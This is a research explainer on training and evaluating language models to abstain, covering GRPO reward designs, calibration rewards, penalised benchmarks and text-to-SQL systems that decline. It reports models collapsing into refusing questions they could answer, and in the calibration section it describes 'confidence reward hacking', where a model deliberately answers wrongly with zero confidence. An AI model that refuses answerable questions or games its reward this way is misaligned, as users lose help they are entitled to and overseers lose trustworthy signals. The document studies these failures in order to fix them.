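An experiment with a very small abstention bonus is consistent with this. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that maximised its average reward would guess whenever it had more than a 10% chance of being right. Yet on a set of trivia questions, Qwen3-4B went from almost never abstaining to abstaining about a quarter of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. If Wang and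 colleagues' variant of GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the 0.1 bonus had the same effect as a large one in groups without a correct answer.

They also found that models learn to abstain quickly. In another model, MiMo-7B, wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while correct answers became much more common only later. Learning to abstain this early can be harmful, because the model has not yet had time to find correct answers it could have learned. Gao and colleagues examined the groups of responses from which a model learns when to abstain, and found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. Each such group makes abstention more likely.

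Llama 3.1 8B, trained with TruthRL's reward and batches of 64, soon abstained on every question. All the replies in each group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. With batches of 128 and 256, accuracy also dropped early in training, but less severely.

The size of the abstention reward still matters in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Wei and colleagues measured abstention rates of 15.4% with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with 0.5. But a developer can't rely on a smaller reward to prevent the trap, because the reward's size has no effect in the groups that cause it.

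### KARL's two stages

KARL's reward depends on whether the model currently seems able to answer the question. If a group of the model's responses to that question contains at least one correct answer, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If the group contains none, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. TruthRL had tested a similar approach, but it assessed the model's knowledge before training began. The approach didn't help, which the paper attributes to the model's knowledge changing during training. KARL repeats the assessment for every group.

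This reward doesn't remove the trap by itself. In a group of one abstention and three wrong answers, the abstention is rewarded with 1 and each wrong answer with −1, so the abstention's advantage is again +1.73. KARL avoids the trap by training in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use a plain binary reward. Such a group has no effect under that reward, so the model can improve its answers. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question and turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

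Tests of other mixtures support this explanation. When the first stage used only KARL's reward, the final model answered 36.0% of questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for the equal mix. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage can't reward abstentions that the model never produces.

The table compares the methods on Natural Questions, without retrieved passages.

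| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL is better in both cases, based on a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention. TruthRL's reward instead penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones on that basis still favours KARL for Llama, by 26.0 points to 23.4, but favours TruthRL for Qwen, by 6.8 to 2.1. Under that rule, a model that knows few of the answers should abstain often, so an abstention rate of 83% is a failure only if the model could have answered many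 of the questions it declined.

### Silence on questions the model can answer

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, showed that this can happen. They consider rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering is worth q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is positive when:

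q > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer above the threshold and abstain below it. Che and colleagues prove that a model trained in small steps can instead drift towards abstaining on everything. Their proof requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer different questions using shared parameters and a signal with a limited range.
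- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose in place of an answer.

Because hard and easy questions share parameters, training that lowers the chance of answering a hard question also lowers the chance of answering an easy one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty can bring it back quickly. Their effects on the decision to answer are both multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%.

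A developer could easily miss that a model is learning to abstain on everything, because the training curve shows steady improvement. Suppose the model is right about 30% of the questions, and a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 1. Answering everything scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while abstaining on everything scores 0, so the average reward rises from −0.4 to 0 as the model stops answering.

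Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse". On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100%.

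A larger, 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It started answering again after more than 6,000 steps, but this was a single run, and few developers would keep training a model for that long after it stopped answering.

These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the collapse can occur without the distortion that Gao and colleagues identified. Dividing also removes the effect of the penalty's size once answers become rare. In a group of three abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a lone correct answer gets +1.73. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developer set a penalty that calls for 90% confidence.

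Che and colleagues give two reasons why TruthRL didn't collapse. Its penalty is 1, for which the correct threshold is already 50%, so the second problem makes no difference. They also think its training data, which were curated or came with retrieved passages, probably made the average reward for answering everything positive. This second explanation fits the results for Llama with retrieved passages, since Llama gave more correct answers than wrong ones before training. It fits the other results less well. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B initially got 30.6% of the CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong, yet it still answered about a third of them after TruthRL. TruthRL's abstentions were also free text with no special first token, a case Che and colleagues haven't tested.

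### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. Its reward is:

reward = α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much a correct answer is worth. The last part, based on the Brier score, is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, ordinary software withholds any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

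If training rewarded only accurate confidence, a model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly could earn more reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

| Average reward | Best attempt, confidence 0.3 | Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| α = 2 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can arise on practical datasets. They prove that an α of at least 1 removes the incentive. Che and colleagues recommend a value above 1, because at exactly 1 the benefit of trying approaches zero as the chance of being right does.

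With α set to 2, coverage for the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. But the researchers used a small trained classifier to read the confidence from the model's internal activity. They haven't tested confidence that the model writes as text, which is all most users of a closed model could see.

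This design suits a receiving program in one respect, because ordinary code decides when to return "no answer" and can return it in a fixed form. The developer can also change the threshold without retraining the model. But the program has to keep the withheld answer from reaching the next component, and a single score doesn't show why an answer is missing.

### A threshold set by the user

Another approach keeps abstention as an action but lets the user set how cautious the model should be. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts a target p in the prompt. If p is 0.9, at least 90% of the answers the model gives should be correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p / (1 − p) for a wrong answer, so answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds p.

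An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used this reward with GRPO, but its model behaved the same way whatever the target. He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, and in those groups the size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages. Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the advantages for one abstention and three wrong answers at two targets.

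| | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| GRPO: abstention / wrong answer | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| RLEC at the start: abstention / wrong answer | +0.75 / −0.25 | +6.75 / −2.25 |
| RLEC at the end: abstention / wrong answer | +0.375 / −0.125 | +0.675 / −0.225 |

Large penalties at high targets would otherwise dominate training and make it unstable, so RLEC multiplies all the rewards by (1 − p)^b, where b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. This doesn't move the threshold, because it scales the rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions equally. When He and colleagues fixed b at 1, the model failed to distinguish the targets. When they fixed b at 0, it distinguished them early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

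In tests of Qwen3-4B on eight sets of questions, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The model also retained nearly all of its ability to answer when told to attempt every question.

The shortfall depends heavily on the subject. Accuracy met every target on school mathematics problems but fell short by an average of 38 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. A model trained only for correct answers fell short by 39 points, so RLEC came only slightly closer to the target, although it did give fewer wrong answers. A larger model with 30 billion parameters still fell short by 37 points. A user who asks for 90% accuracy therefore gets a more cautious model but no guarantee of that accuracy, particularly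 on obscure facts, where missing answers are common.

### Changing abstention with one example

All of these methods train on thousands of questions, but *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses only one. The question is how much a 36-minute payphone call costs if each minute after the sixteenth costs 20 cents, with no rate given for the first sixteen minutes.

In this method, the model writes 32 replies to the problem. A frozen copy of the model receives the same problem with an added instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it isn't. At each token of the 32 replies, training compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the next token and moves the model towards its instructed copy, without using a reward or a correct answer. After ten rounds, the model behaves much as if it always had the instruction.

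Li and Gu tested the result on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, 404 of them unanswerable. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Answerable: correct | Answerable: false alarms | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Training on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
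| Training on 672 unanswerable problems | 89.1% | 1.2% | 83.4% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

Training on the single problem increased abstention more than training on the mixed set, mostly because the mixed set also contained answerable problems. Overall accuracy was 86.6% after training on the single problem and 86.0% after training on 672 unanswerable ones. A model trained on the same problem with the missing rate restored did no better than the original model, so the effect depends more on the missing information than on the subject of payphones or the repeated training. Five short scenarios without any mathematics also worked, with an average accuracy of 80.7%.

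One example can have such a broad effect because the model already detects many missing premises. In nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, the original model's written reasoning identified the gap, but the model still answered in 42.7% of those cases. After training, that share fell to 4.5%. In a separate safety test, the trained model refused slightly more harmful requests, and training didn't make it refuse harmless ones.

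The choice of example still matters. Li and Gu ranked 599 unanswerable problems by how much the model and its instructed copy disagreed about them. The two with the least disagreement produced no useful improvement. But the payphone problem ranked 541st and gave better results than any of the six others they tried, so the ranking can exclude some useless examples but doesn't identify the best one. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 80.4% accuracy after four rounds and fell to 73.1% after ten, below the 75.5% it achieved with the instruction alone.

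The test also favors a cautious model because more than half of its questions are unanswerable. If only 1% were unanswerable, the rates in the table imply that 21% of abstentions would be correct after training on the payphone problem, compared with 56% with the instruction in the prompt. The false alarm rates are imprecise because the trained model wrongly abstained on only about eleven of the 340 answerable questions, and the prompted model on about two. Still, a developer who expects few unanswerable questions may get better results from the instruction than from the training.

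## Telling the model how errors and abstentions are scored

An instruction to abstain when unsure doesn't specify how sure the model has to be. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The preprint attributes such errors to the way developers test models and proposes that each question include the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". A test that does this has an open rubric. In April 2026 *Nature* published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which adds an experiment on four models.

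### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, and neither does a training reward for correct answers alone, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer. They assume that graders will accept some answer, so their proof doesn't cover tests like AbstentionBench, where declining can be the correct response.

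Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in the preprint give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details. A model that gets better at recognising what it doesn't know can therefore fall in the rankings.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, the average score for answering is p − L(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. As with Che and colleagues' training reward, answering is better than abstaining only when p exceeds a threshold:

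t = L / (1 + L)

A tester who wants a particular threshold t can set the penalty at L = t / (1 − t). The last column shows the average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The preprint pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.

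OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows show its figures with penalties applied.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

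On accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 1 reverses the order.

It would be unfair to score a model with a penalty that its prompt didn't state. A model that answers only when it is at least 60% sure is too cautious for a test without penalties and too bold for a test with a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues argue that unless the prompt states the threshold, no model can be best at every threshold except one that is always right. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and GATE, already state their penalties in the instructions.

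### Facts that appear once in training

A penalty can discourage guessing, but it doesn't give the model the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model would produce errors even if its training text contained none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by reading it. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the initial stage where it learns to predict text.

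The argument uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If many birthdays turn up only once in a large sample, many others probably don't turn up at all, and the share seen once estimates how often the next one will be new. A model that imitates the text will still give dates for these people, and nearly all of them will be wrong. The exact bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share seen once, W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated to the text. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model would get at least 18% wrong.

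A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ because it no longer imitates the training text. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that invented answers are inevitable. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and whether it does depends partly on which tests developers want the model to do well on.

### A check that looks harmful until errors cost something

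For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues asked four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that each question has a single, indisputable answer and that most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included. Models therefore probably make fewer errors on everyday questions.

The researchers also tested a simple consistency check, which compares two replies to the same question and abstains if they disagree. A model's answers usually stay the same when it has learned the fact, but often change when it is guessing, as they did for Kalai's birthday.

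The check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 when no rubric was stated, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would remove it. With a stated rubric, it improved every model's score at every penalty. If a check loses ten correct answers per 100 questions, it has to prevent more than ten errors to be worthwhile at a penalty of 1. Preventing four errors is enough at a penalty of 3, and preventing two is enough at a penalty of 9.

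Without the check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Abstaining on all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, even a fairly knowledgeable model that answered every question and got 71% right would score 0.71 − 3 × 0.29, or −0.16. It could avoid a negative score by answering only when its chance of being right was above 75%. Either the models didn't adjust enough to the penalty, or they overestimated their chances of being right.

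Ordinary software decides when to abstain and can return a fixed status, as with Che and colleagues' confidence threshold. But the check needs two replies to every question, and it misses any error the model repeats in both.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it could do, which depends on the user and the purpose, so they settle for somewhat arbitrary thresholds stated in the prompt. A bank's developers could set one in their system prompt, but someone asking a chatbot about a medicine is unlikely to write "be 90% sure".

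They also call the division into correct, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". It leaves out hedged answers and vaguer ones such as "sometime in autumn", which would have been true of Kalai's birthday. A biography with one false detail also counts the same as one that is mostly invented.

### Prompts that pay for abstention

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that announce a reward for abstaining as well as a penalty for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p), which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 70%. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and gives it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The researchers don't train the model, so the points have no effect outside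 the prompt.

The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. All of the questions have answers, so the study doesn't cover unanswerable ones.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% |
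| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The ordinary instruction made Llama abstain on nearly everything but had a moderate effect on Gemini. I-CALM's results are less extreme, partly because the model has to state its confidence. Without that requirement, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions.

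Fewer wrong answers could simply mean more abstentions, so after each abstention Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess. They subtracted the share of correct answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. By this measure, I-CALM did 28.7% better on average than ranking answers by the model's stated confidence and accepting the same number from the top. It did 78% better with Llama and 16% better with Gemini, but 8% worse with GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, a program that applied its own cut-off to the stated confidence would do slightly better.

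Zong and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini some extreme payoffs, apparently without the five principles. The fourth column gives the confidence at which a model that maximised its points would start to answer.

| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Answers that were wrong | Correct answers not withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
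| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 hardly changed GPT-5 mini's results, though it should have made the model abstain on almost every question. A reward of 40 for abstaining had a clear effect, but the model still gave about two thirds of the correct answers it could have given, even though each scored 39 points less than abstaining. It seems to treat the numbers as a general hint to be careful rather than calculate a confidence threshold from them.

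This may be why the models in the *Nature* experiment did so badly at high penalties, though Zong and colleagues ran the extreme payoffs on only one small model. An open rubric makes a test fair, but a developer can't assume a model will follow the stated threshold unless it has been trained to, as in RLEC.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark that penalized wrong answers from the start. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. They aren't told the size of the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

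Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the benchmark's measures are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct)

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, so its threshold is 50%. Abstentions and partially correct answers count as zero, and hedges can too. In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the grader has to mark the reply as not attempted. A model can therefore offer guesses this way without risking a penalty, but a program that extracts the first person named in the reply would store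 Goldman, the wrong answer.

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In its launch statement, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that trying something that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. Kalai and colleagues want to add confidence targets to coding tests too, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software pass tests. The case for penalizing errors is stronger for facts, because running tests exposes many bad code changes, while a user may have no way to notice a wrong date.

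In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. The table shows four of the models. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates and, for Claude 4.1 Opus, from its index of 4.8. The last column shows the scores for the same answers with a penalty of 3.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
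|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 | −108 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 | −57 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 | −50 |

GPT-5 shared the lead on accuracy, with 39 questions right, but it gave wrong answers to 49 of the other 61, a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, so a model can rank at the top on accuracy and near the bottom on hallucination.

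The best model in the table depends on the penalty for wrong answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 lead with no penalty, Claude 4.1 Opus leads with a penalty of 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku leads with a penalty of 3, even though it gets less than half as many answers right. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument for stating the penalty, since a model given the penalty could adjust how often it answers.

With a penalty of 1, a very knowledgeable model can also score well while guessing freely. Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with a hallucination rate above 81%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. To beat Claude's score of 4.8 at that rate, it must have answered more than 47% of the questions correctly.

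Newer models do much better on the test. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy and released a version with 3,000 questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answers wrongly. The most accurate model therefore still gives a wrong answer to 57% of the questions it doesn't get right, although this now happens far less often.

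Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a program that always abstained would have a rate of zero.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate). Under these weights, an additional correct answer can lower a model's total. A model with 79 correct answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions per 100 questions earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had abstained on, it earns 8 points for accuracy. But its 12 errors are now 60% of the 20 questions it didn't get right, so it earns only 2 points for avoiding hallucinations,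 and its total falls to 10. The benchmark's own score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, would rise from 67 to 68.

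## A database assistant that declines questions it cannot express

Many companies let staff query a database in ordinary language. A language model translates the question into SQL, a task called text-to-SQL, and the database runs the query. If the model misreads the question, the query usually still runs and returns a plausible number.

Allowing the model to return null instead of a query helps only a little. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models 1,800 sound questions and a flawed version of each. The reply had a field that accepted either SQL or null. The table shows averages across the models.

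| What the prompt said about the question | Flaws recognised | Sound questions given a query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| It may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| It is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

Without a warning, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised only 49.2% of the flaws. With the milder warning, the models recognised over 90% of contradictions but only 24% of ambiguous questions. With stronger warnings, they caught more flaws but also rejected many sound questions.

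A designer can instead take the decision away from the model. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes such a system, based on one Wu led at Apple between 2021 and 2024. Sales staff used it for about two years to ask about sales, stock, forecasts and store visitors. Its main rule is that a component that can make things up may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns.

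### One request, from question to value

Wu divides the work into four roles. The interpreter extracts details from what the user types, and the elicitor asks for whatever is missing. Both may use a language model. The grounder matches the details to a question the system can answer, and the compiler turns that question into SQL. The grounder and compiler are ordinary code.

In one of Wu's examples, the user begins by typing only "sales":

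1. The interpreter records "sales" as the measure and leaves the other details blank.
2. The grounder reports that the request is incomplete.
3. The elicitor asks for more details.
4. The user types "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton", and the interpreter records all three.
5. The grounder finds a template with a place for each detail and fills it in.
6. The system asks the user to confirm the question: "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?"
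7. The user agrees, the compiler builds the SQL, and the database runs it.
8. The system puts the result into a sentence.

The system had a few thousand templates, each specifying which table to query, which columns hold the details and how to add up the figures. Someone who knows the data makes these choices once, when writing the template. The compiler always produces the same SQL for the same question, so an auditor can reconstruct the query from the confirmed question alone.

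A language model may also phrase the final sentence, which could reintroduce an invented number. In the Apple system, this step mostly filled in a template. If a model writes the sentence, code should insert the number afterwards, and a program receiving the answer should read the value directly from the database result.

The confirmation also needs to show everything the system has assumed. In another of Wu's examples, a user types "phone sales in Riverton" and immediately receives a figure for 27 January 2024. The user never chose that date and sees it only in the answer.

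### Where a request without a match stops

The grounder must return either a question or an explicit failure. Suppose the user asks how satisfied phone customers in Riverton are, and no template covers satisfaction. The interpreter records "phones" and "Riverton" but doesn't recognise a measure, so the grounder reports a failure. The elicitor asks what the user wants to measure, and the user replies "customer satisfaction". The system doesn't recognise this either, so the elicitor stops asking and suggests the nearest questions the system can answer, such as phone sales in Riverton. The compiler never runs, so the system doesn't produce a query or a number.

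The system also detects requests whose details conflict. A store can be both "premium-tier" and "standard authorized", so adding the sales of the two classes counts some stores twice. If premium-tier stores sold 300 phones and standard authorized stores sold 500, and both figures include the same 100 phones sold by stores in both classes, the sum is 800 but the stores sold only 700. When a user asks for both classes, the system points out that they named two and asks them to choose one. A model writing its own SQL might return 800 without mentioning the overlap.

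The user may have wanted the 700, though, which is a valid answer that the system can't give unless someone has written a template for it. A failure from the grounder therefore shows only that the system can't express the question, not that the database lacks the answer. The grounder also checks only the question, so a confirmed question can still return a NULL or a total that leaves out a NULL without warning.

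### Structural and statistical abstention

Wu calls this approach structural abstention. The system has no way to represent an unanswerable request, so it can decline without estimating its confidence. In statistical abstention, the system produces a candidate answer, then estimates whether to trust it, for example by checking whether several attempts agree.

Structural abstention fails if an unanswerable question looks like an answerable one. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?" The database records attendance but not capacity. A model averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4. Wu's system could make a similar mistake if its interpreter dropped the word "capacity". The confirmation would then mention only average attendance, and the user would have to notice the missing word.

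In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Morris Lee (2026) measured how often a related design, QueryProof, makes such mistakes. QueryProof uses a small model to write the SQL, but rules to determine whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. The rules rely on a list of defined business measures and the database's actual columns. QueryProof answered 24 of the 40 answerable test questions, all correctly, and withheld an answer to the rest. But it also answered 13 questions that it should have declined or asked the user to clarify, including 9 of the 16 unanswerable ones.

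Overall, 35.1% of QueryProof's answers were wrong or unwarranted, compared with 75.4% for a larger model prompted directly. The larger model had none of QueryProof's rules or definitions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The test was small and used invented company data. Lee also found that five phrases in QueryProof's vocabulary had come from the test questions and removed them before the final run, but they may already have influenced the design. A confirmation step, which QueryProof lacks, might have caught some of the 13 unwarranted answers.

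### Scoring a system that can decline

TrustSQL scores a system with a penalty c for each error:

| | The system gives a correct query | The system gives a wrong query | The system declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | +1 | −c | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | – | −c | +1 |

Here, a system earns a point for declining an unanswerable question, and any query it writes for one counts as wrong. Kalai and colleagues instead propose telling models about scoring rules that give no points for abstaining.

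Suppose a test has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions. A system answers 45 of the answerable questions correctly and 5 wrongly, and it declines 45 of the unanswerable ones but answers the other 5. It scores 90 with no penalty for mistakes and 90 − 10 × 10 = −10 with a penalty of 10 per mistake. A system that declines everything scores 50 in both cases.

Lee and colleagues also use a penalty equal to the number of questions, so a single error makes the total negative. They suggest a high penalty for places such as hospitals, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

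A system can score well while answering few questions. On questions about flights, GPT-3.5 with a filter for unanswerable questions scored 88.9 with no penalty and −2.5 with a penalty of 10. Adding a check on the finished SQL changed the scores to 54.5 and 51.4. With the penalty of 10, the system with the check scored slightly higher than a system that declined everything would have, but it correctly answered only 9% of the answerable questions, down from 79% without the check. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the same problem can arise with any system that earns points for declining.

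### Choosing a threshold for 5% errors

A penalty specifies how bad an error is, but the designer still has to decide when the system should decline. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, choose a confidence threshold that keeps errors below a target rate. Their system samples several answers to each question and uses the agreement between them as its confidence score. It also needs a calibration set, which is a collection of questions with known answers. The designer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

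(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration questions and α is the target. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the system getting the next question wrong.

Suppose a company has 199 calibration questions and wants errors below 5%.

| Minimum agreement | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong + 1) / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 41 | 21% |
| 50% | 160 | 19 | 10% |
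| 70% | 130 | 9 | 5% |
| 90% | 80 | 3 | 2% |

The company would choose 70%, the lowest threshold in the table that meets the target. The system would then decline 69 of the 199 questions. The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Of the 130 answers it gives, 9 (6.9%) are wrong, so a user who expects at most 5% of the answers they receive to be wrong would be misled.

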